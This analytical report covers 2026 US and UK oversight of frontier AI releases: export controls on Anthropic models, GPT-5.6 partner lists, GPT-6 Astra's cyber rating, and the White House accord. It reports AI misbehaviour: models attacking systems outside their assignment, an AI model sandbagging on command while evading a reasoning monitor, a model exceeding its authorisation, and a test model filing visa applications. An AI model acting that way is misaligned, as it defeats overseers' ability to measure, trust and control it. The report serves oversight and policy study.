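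Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three commitments by Anthropic, according to the law firm Spencer Fane: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to inform it of malicious activity. Anthropic's own post the same day is more specific:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give chosen government partners earlier and wider access before broad release. They will get both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test.
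- Anthropic will quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test the repairs, and show them its reports on attackers before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing across the industry.

The company also set up a team to monitor reports of new jailbreaks around the clock. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a way to score jailbreaks on four criteria: how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they need, and how easily someone could find them. Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but it might score fairly high on the last two because Anthropic also called it simple.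 The published outline does not explain how to combine the four scores, so the drafters have yet to settle the kind of disagreement that led to the shutdown.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is awkward for the government, which had shut the models down over the old safeguards. It does not quite contradict the official who said CAISI had rejected Anthropic's first changes, since a filter can be strong overall and still handle one method badly. But the public heard this assessment from Anthropic, without CAISI's own reasoning.

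### Are these commitments voluntary?

Anthropic's commitments are voluntary on paper. No statute requires them, and Anthropic describes its aim as a voluntary standard. It had also been giving the government early access for nearly two years, so its promise of more partly continued existing work. In its post, Anthropic sets no minimum number of days for government testing and does not promise to wait for the results.

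But Anthropic made the promises while the government was keeping its best products off the market, and Lutnick wrote them into his letters. In the letter of 26 June he also reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. If Anthropic stopped giving early access next year, it could expect another letter. Lutnick's public account did not make the arrangement sound voluntary either. He wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes the post in full.

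Anthropic could probably scale back the joint research and the offer of computing power without much risk. Its commitments to give early access, repair jailbreaks and report misuse are closer to conditions for staying on the market. These conditions may be sensible, and Anthropic might have accepted most of them if officials had simply asked, but it is no longer really free to refuse them.

The order probably affected other developers too. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

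### Speed, and what the government gave up for it

The best defence of the order is that some threats require a quick response. If criminals had been sharing a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, every hour the model stayed online would have given them more time to attack hospitals and banks. An ordinary export rule can take months, but the department issued this letter about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent. Officials also say they tried persuasion first. One told Politico that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP.

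The need to act quickly can justify an order issued before all the evidence is in, but it does not explain why the letter left out the government's reasons or why the department never published criteria for bringing the models back online. Officials who had enough evidence to shut down a product could have described that evidence in a paragraph. Anthropic had to guess what would satisfy several agencies, then change its filter again when two of them said no.

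Four members of Congress, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, raised these problems in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the dangerous capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had judged every model by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. They asked who could restore access and on what criteria. They also asked about a statutory process that has the department consult other agencies and notify the public before it identifies an emerging technology to control. If that process applied, the department may have been able to act so quickly because it skipped those steps.

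The shutdown also hurt people who had nothing to do with the dispute. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Thubron reported in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion said each day without the model eroded the company's ability to survive. Legion may be exaggerating, since it is a litigant and the model had been on sale for only three days, but a small firm that builds its service on one model can't replace it overnight. The loss of Mythos 5 is harder to defend. A small number of partners were using it to find and repair flaws in important software, and the government took it away from them for two weeks because of a gap in a different product's filters.

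The R Street Institute objects on practical grounds that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can trace a chip by its serial number, but a request to a model does not show the user's nationality, so the controls are a bad way to separate foreigners from Americans. They proved very effective at shutting a model down for everyone, however, and the objection has less force if that was Lutnick's goal all along.

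Anthropic does not object to such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model that poses unacceptable risks, with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. Congress could write such a power and still let officials act quickly. An emergency order could take effect the same day and expire after two weeks unless officials gave the developer their evidence in writing and persuaded a judge to extend it. Under that rule, the government could still have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June, but it would have had to persuade a judge by 26 June to keep it offline.

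## GPT-5.6 and the partner lists: the government's say over who gets a model first

While Claude Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6, a model that officials compared to Mythos. On 24 June 2026 Sam Altman told his staff that the company would first offer it to a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, according to two people who spoke to The Information. This time officials issued no order and cited no law. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

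### From the request to the public release

GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which is cheaper; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI showed the models to the government for about a month before the launch, including at Altman's meetings with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government's request to restrict the launch came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. Stan calls it the first time the US government had made such a request of an American AI company before a launch.

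On the day Altman spoke to his staff, he discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. That would have avoided a repeat of the confusion over Fable 5.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, gives the best account of what the company agreed to. OpenAI wrote that it had shown officials its plans and the models' abilities, and that "at their request" it was starting with trusted partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Partners could use the models through OpenAI's programming interface and its coding tool, Codex, but not yet in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It agreed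 because it considered this the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", but OpenAI wrote in its public post only that it had shared the partners' participation. Executives told WIRED, in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, that the company sent the government a list and got feedback on it, but they couldn't give details of how the White House was approving customers. "Feedback" could mean anything from a comment to a veto. Only a case in which OpenAI wanted a partner and officials did not would show which, and nobody has reported one.

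About 20 organisations got the preview. Quartz relayed a Bloomberg report that Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock would be one way to access it. OpenAI planned to add more customers the following week, including some abroad. On the evening of Tuesday 7 July, OpenAI announced that it was expanding the preview globally and would release the models to the public that Thursday, according to The News' *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 goes public Thursday after US standoff*.

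A source told Axios that the administration had approved OpenAI's broad rollout of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that the Commerce Department gave its approval after further tests by CAISI, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the centre's questions. The evidence for the approval is limited because it comes from a single unnamed source. Reuters, in *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports*, could not immediately verify it, and neither the company nor the government immediately responded. But OpenAI announced its launch date the same night, which fits the source's account.

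Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) confirmed the public release on 9 July, so the restricted preview had lasted 13 days. The News exaggerated when it described a "monthlong standoff". Thirteen days is about a quarter of the 49 days that a leading model typically keeps its lead, by Epoch AI's count. The request may have delayed the release by less than 13 days, and OpenAI has not published the date it would otherwise have chosen. OpenAI also gave its own reason for going slowly, which was that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

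The release roughly followed the sequence in the June executive order, although the framework and its classified threshold were not due until August. OpenAI judged that Sol did not reach "Critical", a threshold in its own rules for dangerous cyber capabilities. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI considered it competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. Axios' source said that officials intervened because of this "Mythos-like" capability, so OpenAI's judgement that Sol fell short of Critical apparently did not satisfy them.

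### Why a request was enough

A developer that receives an informal request has to guess what will happen if it refuses. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse officials and lose its two best models, and a similar order would have cut off OpenAI's customers. Even without an order, a refusal could have hurt OpenAI the next time it needed the government's goodwill, and OpenAI was then helping officials write the framework for all its later releases.

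OpenAI could have thought an order unlikely and still decided that agreeing was safer. The preview lasted 13 days, and Fable 5 was offline for about 19. If a day offline is as bad for a developer as a day's delay, refusing is the worse choice only when the chance of an order is above 13/19, or 68%. But losing a model that customers already rely on is probably much worse than launching late. If each day offline is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 23%. This calculation is rough, and OpenAI didn't know in June how long either period would last.

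All of this is inference about OpenAI's motives. The documents show that the government asked and that OpenAI agreed but disliked the arrangement. No published document contains a threat. The think tank RUSI interprets the events of June as Washington making a public example of Anthropic to show what it can do. That is plausible, but a developer can draw that lesson without an official intending it. Worry about compulsion also predates the export order. On 5 May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that developers recognised they needed to work with the government to avoid "more draconian steps".

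OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to agree. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that outside experts were due to keep attacking the safeguards for another two weeks. OpenAI wanted to learn whether its filters blocked too much legitimate work, and a short preview with 20 customers is useful for that regardless of who suggests it. The government changed how OpenAI released GPT-5.6, and probably when, but the evidence does not show that it forced OpenAI to agree.

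### CNBC's report on Glasswing and Daybreak

Eight days after the public release, CNBC reported that officials were taking over the choice of partners more generally. The story covered both Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar group OpenAI had set up for its own cybersecurity model.

The claims in the story, which ChinaTechNews reprinted, have uneven support. Two people said the administration was dictating access. Only one said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval of each participant. One person, perhaps the same one, said the new Gold Eagle programme would put the White House in charge of those approvals. Other outlets repeated the story with more confidence than this warrants. Constantin (2026) headlined her version *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*, but her account relies on CNBC's sources.

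A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve AI releases and that testing and meetings are voluntary. This accurately describes the executive order, but it is hard to believe as a description of what officials had been doing that summer. Altman had told his staff that the government was approving customers, and Lutnick had publicly credited the government with approving Fable 5. For four days at the end of June, Anthropic needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to anyone other than the organisations on Lutnick's list. In October, the government withheld framework records that included 28 messages to developers about early partners.

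CNBC was therefore right that officials had a say over partners, but "dictating" is harder to support. No public document shows an official overruling a developer's choice after the export controls ended on 30 June. The 28 messages might contain refusals or routine replies of "no objection".

CNBC also wrote that the companies had made these decisions themselves "until now", but the change was less sudden than that suggests. The GPT-5.6 preview had started three weeks earlier. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier model for chosen "cyber defenders", Altman had already promised to work with the government on who should have access, according to a news report copied on techyes.

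CNBC thought the new approvals left the future of both programmes in doubt. But in October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into its own verification programme, where the company decides who qualifies. Either officials took over less of the selection than CNBC's source expected, or their approvals apply only to the short period before a model's release.

### What Gold Eagle does

Gold Eagle is the vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order called for. The administration gave it that name at its launch on 14 July. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) traces it to section 2(d) of the order. It exists partly because two organisations scanning the same program may each pay to find the same flaw and then both report it.

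The Treasury runs the clearinghouse with help from other agencies. Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, a platform the government operates with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Staff remove duplicate reports and check whether each flaw is real. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws to fix first and how to fix them without disrupting the companies affected, according to a senior official quoted in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The clearinghouse sends the details to software makers and the operators of important systems. At launch, officials were still building a way to do this without leaks.

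None of that involves deciding who may use a model. The White House (2026) did not mention approving access when it launched Gold Eagle. Seven weeks later, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, described the clearinghouse as a voluntary scheme for handling flaws. The executive order puts the choice of trusted partners in a different section, as part of the framework for covered models.

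The two programmes could still plausibly be connected. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA have leading roles in both parts of the order. Officials also told CyberScoop that closed models such as Mythos would help search for flaws (*White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*). An organisation that scans software for Gold Eagle may therefore need one of those models, and whoever admits organisations to that work would have some influence over who gets it. CNBC's source may have been describing a plan to use Gold Eagle in this way, or may have confused two programmes run by the same agencies.

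On the public record, Gold Eagle is a cybersecurity repair service, and only one unnamed person has claimed that it controls access to new models. If officials did intend businesses to get new models through it, they gave them little help in doing so. Days after the launch, Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) pointed out that nobody had explained how private companies would join or what rules would apply.

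### What a place on the list is worth

Early access may give an organisation a lead over its competitors as well as a head start on repairs. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to defensive work, but OpenAI mentioned no such limit in its post on GPT-5.6, which it also promoted for coding and biology. A software company among the first 20 could have spent 13 days building products with a model its rivals could not buy. With another model, the lead could last much longer, because the executive order limits how long the government has access but not how long a developer can restrict a model to its partners.

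The security case for letting officials choose is that they know things a developer doesn't. An intelligence agency may know that a respectable-looking company answers to a foreign government. If officials' suspicions are correct, the South Korean telecoms company that reportedly had access to Mythos is an example. Officials can also compare several developers' lists and notice, say, that none includes a water utility. And they can favour organisations that would never be valuable customers. The executive order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

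But officials who can add a rural hospital to a partner list can also add a donor's company or leave out a critic's. Critics told Roytburg and Nolan that without published criteria or an appeal, the government can favor some companies over others and leave those it excludes without legal recourse. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI and now criticizes its recent decisions, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. The concern is plausible because the administration was in a court dispute with Anthropic while it was deciding who could use Anthropic's models.

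There is no evidence that favouritism shaped the GPT-5.6 list, but almost no information is public that would allow anyone to check. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 organisations. No public report identifies an organisation that officials added or removed.

Slightly more is known about foreign governments. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. Its main example only partly supports this, because the European Commission was still waiting for Mythos but already had GPT-5.5-Cyber. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that he wanted trusted partners to help set common standards for controlling such models, instead of having the rules imposed on them.

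Other critics object more to delay than to unfairness. David Sacks warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors, since a developer is worth less if the government can delay its most valuable product. Mark Pincus, who has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target".

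Sacks's argument is much stronger if attackers can download an equally good Chinese model, because a partner list then delays American customers without protecting anyone. Axios cited two evaluations that it said showed Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American ones in cybersecurity. The British and American tests of Kimi K3 a month later suggest otherwise, since it was still well behind the strongest American models. A partner list could therefore still keep valuable capabilities from attackers in the summer of 2026, though perhaps not for long.

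The government could keep its role and still reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing its criteria, answering each request within a few days, and reporting how many names it turned down. Secrecy about the names has some justification while a model is restricted, because attackers might try to steal a partner's login. But Anthropic named its Glasswing launch partners at once, so the danger can't be very great. That justification ended for GPT-5.6 on 9 July, when the model became available to everyone, and OpenAI could have published the list that day if its partners agreed.

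## GPT-6 Astra and the White House accord: developers judge their own models

In June 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 fell short of "Critical", the top level of cyber danger in its own rules, but government officials asked it to restrict the launch anyway. OpenAI itself found that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, did reach that level. It decided that its safeguards were good enough and began releasing the model on 3 September. Its posts about the release mention no such request.

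### Four weeks from warning to release

OpenAI first warned the public on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, it had concluded from experts' assessments and tests over the previous few days that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and promised to work with "relevant government agencies" on testing.

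Acting on a doubt was sensible because a developer that waits for proof may spend weeks training and using a dangerous model without extra protection. OpenAI also had a recent reason for caution, since other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyberattack test earlier that summer. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

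On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical and that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release it. Two days later OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. It planned to offer the model to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

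OpenAI planned a head start of only days for Astra, although it considered the model more dangerous than GPT-5.6, which partners had to themselves for 13 days. With Astra, OpenAI relied more on restricting what the model would do than on restricting who could use it. At first only a small group of testers got its advanced cyber functions, and other defenders were to follow through a tier called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 92% of requests for a demonstration exploit with Daybreak Blue access and 2.4% without it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards may interrupt ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

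Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses got the model first so that they could address vulnerabilities. Their head start of a few days gave them very little time to do so. Six weeks after the launch of Mythos Preview, open-source maintainers had fixed only a small share of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra's functions therefore matter much more than the head start.

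### What "Critical" means and who decides

A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI calls a model Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find such flaws and build exploits of every severity level in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, when someone has given it only a general goal.

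OpenAI has defined the level below, High, as the ability to build a zero-day exploit that works remotely against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. The border between the levels therefore depends on words such as "many" and on how much the model can do alone.

To test this, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system, some standard tools, and a goal. They supervised the work for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts noticed that the test version lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

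OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also contains results from Irregular, a private security company. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These results don't clearly meet the definition. OpenAI reports successes against two hardened targets, which is weak support for "many", and Irregular reports none, although the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI deserves some credit for applying its rule strictly, because a Critical rating required stronger safeguards and delayed the launch. But a developer in a greater hurry could have cited Irregular's result, kept Astra's rating at High and released it with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's framework gave nobody outside the company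 the power to overrule such a decision.

OpenAI made the decision about safeguards internally too. Its staff wrote a confidential report, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided the protections were sufficient. OpenAI can also change the framework itself. On 18 August, while still assessing Astra, it announced that it would revise the framework. It described the changes as additions, but it could weaken the framework by the same process.

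Government testers had no visible part in the Critical finding. UK AISI examined how Astra behaves and how easily others can monitor its reasoning, but OpenAI does not cite that work as evidence for the cyber rating. The system card lists no American agency among the outside testers. American officials may still have tested Astra, since OpenAI had promised to work with them and the June order's framework was ready. If they received the model on 7 August, they had it 27 days before the first Daybreak organisations, close to the order's 30-day maximum. The NSA's classified test has its own threshold, and Astra could have passed it without the public knowing.

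### The launch claims and the system card

On 3 September, OpenAI both promoted its new model and warned about it. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the most intelligent and most aligned in the world, where "aligned" means that a model does what people intend. Sam Altman wrote on X that he believed it was the world's best model for cybersecurity, among other fields (Sriram, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap in capability" (NDTV, 2026) and told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, opened by stating that Astra was Critical.

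As with Mythos Preview, the warning was also good publicity. The danger seems real in Astra's case too, but some of the launch claims look weaker when compared with the system card.

OpenAI claimed that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known flaws in Chrome. The system card concedes that the score may be "artificially inflated", because Astra may have learned about old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a version with 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws. Astra's ability to exploit flaws is therefore real, but the 100% score is a poor measure of it.

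Most customers also can't buy the capabilities behind the claim to be best at cybersecurity. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI had limited the model to defensive tasks such as reviewing code and blocked exploit creation for the time being.

The description of Astra as "most intelligent" was debatable on launch day. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 points on its general index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A general index combines many skills, so Astra could still lead in some fields.

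The system card compares Astra with earlier OpenAI models, so OpenAI has better evidence that Astra is the company's most aligned model than that it is the world's. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted an easier target outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Researchers designed the test after the Hugging Face break-in, which had given OpenAI good reason to fear this kind of failure.

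Outside testers were less reassured. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version. In about half of the samples at the highest effort setting, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. A model may behave better when it suspects a test, so Apollo considered Astra's low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence either way. In simulations, UK AISI saw Astra attack targets outside its assignment. On 9 September OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of the limits of testing, warning that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

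### A threshold works only if the model tries

The system card's most important finding for testing concerns "sandbagging", when a model deliberately does badly on a test. A developer that relies on capability thresholds must be able to detect this. One way is to read the model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering.

OpenAI gave Astra a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and told it to underperform. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its working notes caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to secretly underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

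Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, and there is no sign that it held back in the cyber tests, where it scored well enough to reach the top level. The result is more worrying for later models, because if one could stay just below a threshold without anyone noticing, OpenAI would apply weaker safeguards than the model needed, and the NSA might fail to classify it as covered. An outside tester could resist commercial pressure better than the developer, but could be fooled in the same way.

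No law required OpenAI to publish the experiment in such detail. The company also disclosed an unfavorable finding, that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A developer that judges its own models can still be candid about them, but readers cannot know what it left out.

### Why OpenAI shelved the next version

On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what it was authorised to do.

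OpenAI released a model it considered extremely capable at cyberattack, and withheld a later version because of how it behaved. These decisions are consistent because filters and restricted accounts can keep a dangerous ability away from criminals, but give less protection when the model oversteps while working for an honest user. OpenAI also monitors Astra for such behaviour, but admits that the monitoring can miss things and that harm can occur before any intervention. It wrote in the system card that there is "no substitute" for good alignment in the model.

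OpenAI's decision to shelve the product is decent evidence that a company's own tests can stop a launch. It had planned to start selling the product within weeks, and reportedly gave it up because of the test results, not an order from officials. Sceptics may suspect that OpenAI also feared the damage another public incident would do to its reputation, but it held the product back either way.

OpenAI announced its worry about Astra within a day of forming it, but most people learned the news about GPT-6.1 Astra from the Journal. A shelved model may never get a system card, although Mythos Preview did. Outsiders need to know how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped, and whether the problem was new or a worse form of one already present in Astra, which was on the market.

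### Embedded evaluators

Two weeks before the shelving became public, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed one way to check such decisions. His 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. He committed Anthropic to hosting them whether or not others did, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

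Apollo had only three days with Astra and gave this as a reason not to read much into its results. An evaluator embedded at OpenAI could watch a model develop over months, see tests that went badly, and examine models that staff were already using but the company might never release. Such an evaluator could also have confirmed the reason for the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for a leak.

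The main difficulty is keeping evaluators independent. An evaluator who depends on the company for access may hesitate to criticise it, and confidentiality rules could prevent them from warning anyone. Embedding evaluators in the company would be much more useful if they could publish a short verdict without its approval and report serious dangers to the government. A public pledge gives outsiders no right to insist on those terms. An evaluator might be able to enforce a contract with the developer, but the developer could usually decline to renew it.

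### The accord and the demand for incident reports

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and that it has no legal force. The accord therefore gives the government no power to delay a model or fine a company that breaks its promises.

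The White House took a harder tone in October. Its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told Axios that reporting and fixing security incidents involving AI models was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. This comes from UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays the Anadolu Agency's summary of the Axios story. According to UA.News, Axios did not specify how officials would check compliance or what would happen to a company that failed to report.

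The same account gives an example of what officials want to hear about. Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted visa applications through the department's public website, 19 in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, and the model did not compromise the department's systems. Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped.

The applications did little harm, but they show why a reporting rule could be useful. An official who received a strange application through a public form might never guess that an AI model had sent it, but Anthropic could find out from its own records. It is unclear how soon Anthropic noticed or how long it waited to tell the department. A rule with a deadline, such as 72 hours after discovery, would at least let officials judge whether a company had reported late.

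The task force can't create a legal duty by issuing a statement. It would need a statute or an existing power that covers the conduct. But developers have good reason to take the demand seriously after the June export order against Anthropic. If a company hid an incident and was later found out, officials would have an argument for taking similar action. The demand may therefore influence developers more than the accord does, though it is less detailed.

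### The first deadlines

On 3 December officials met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA (2026) quotes the White House's statement on what the companies would do:

- By 31 December 2026 they will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should check that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways.
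- By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place.
- By the same January date, each company "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

The accord is easier to check than most voluntary promises because it sets dates, such as December 31 for having an auditor. But hiring an auditor is only a start, and the wording on the board review is weak, since a company that aimed to hold the meeting by the set date and missed it would still have kept its promise.

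Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, yet those audits work reasonably well because accountants share detailed standards, large listed companies must publish the results, and auditors who approve false accounts can face penalties. The December milestones, as CNA reports them, include no common standard for judging a model and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. If each company writes its own minimum standards, an auditor could confirm that OpenAI had followed its framework with Astra without assessing whether the framework was any good.

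The board committee could be more powerful than it sounds. Unlike outside evaluators, directors can demand internal documents, and a board can usually dismiss a chief executive who ignores it. But directors have to protect the company's interests, and delaying a release by a month can hurt the company even when it benefits everyone else.

If a company misses a deadline, the government can criticise it publicly or use a power it already has under another law. If a company falsely claims to have hired an auditor, customers or investors might be able to sue it under ordinary laws against deception. But forcing a company to hire an auditor would take a statute. The White House could make it harder for companies to break their promises unnoticed by publishing, in February, which of the six had met each deadline and who their auditors were.

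## Britain's AI Security Institute and the request to test in the United States first

UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026, although no British law required OpenAI to provide the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. The White House dropped the request in October, according to the Telegraph.

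### Access by consent

The institute gets models through voluntary agreements with the large developers, as The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* explains. It has no legal power to make a developer provide one.

Developers that do agree to testing can give the institute access that ordinary customers can't get. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes the institute as a "trusted testing partner" that can switch off the filters meant to block cyberattacks. The developer can end this access at any time.

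In return, developers get skilled testing at public expense. A Bloomberg story, carried by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, described the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute has found weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic later listed in their system cards. It also designs test networks with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that knows more about real attacks than most companies do.

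A developer has good reasons to cooperate with the institute, but stronger ones to stay on good terms with Washington, which took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek account of the Politico story, describes the September request as a choice between excluding the British testers and risking the White House's displeasure.

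### What Washington asked for

CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* dates Politico's report to 24 September. Politico cited a senior American official and one person familiar with the matter, and a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Because officials from both countries described the request, there is little doubt that it was made, though it is less clear when.

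The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, whose head had reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. The American official said the White House wanted to review the models and make sure US systems were secure before American partners got the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Bloomberg called it a change of policy, which seems more accurate, since American and British testers had examined Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together in 2024. The official may have meant a practice that began after the June executive order.

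The stated reason makes some sense, because if American officials learn that a model can break into a common kind of system, they can repair their own systems before more people have the model. But this justifies a delay only for as long as the repairs take, and British government testers are an unlikely source of attacks on American networks. The reason looks weaker still for Claude Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was already supplying that model to private organisations in the United States while UK AISI had no access.

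### Did Anthropic comply?

On 9 September, two weeks before the request became public, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests for the first time. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have access. Anthropic had announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad.

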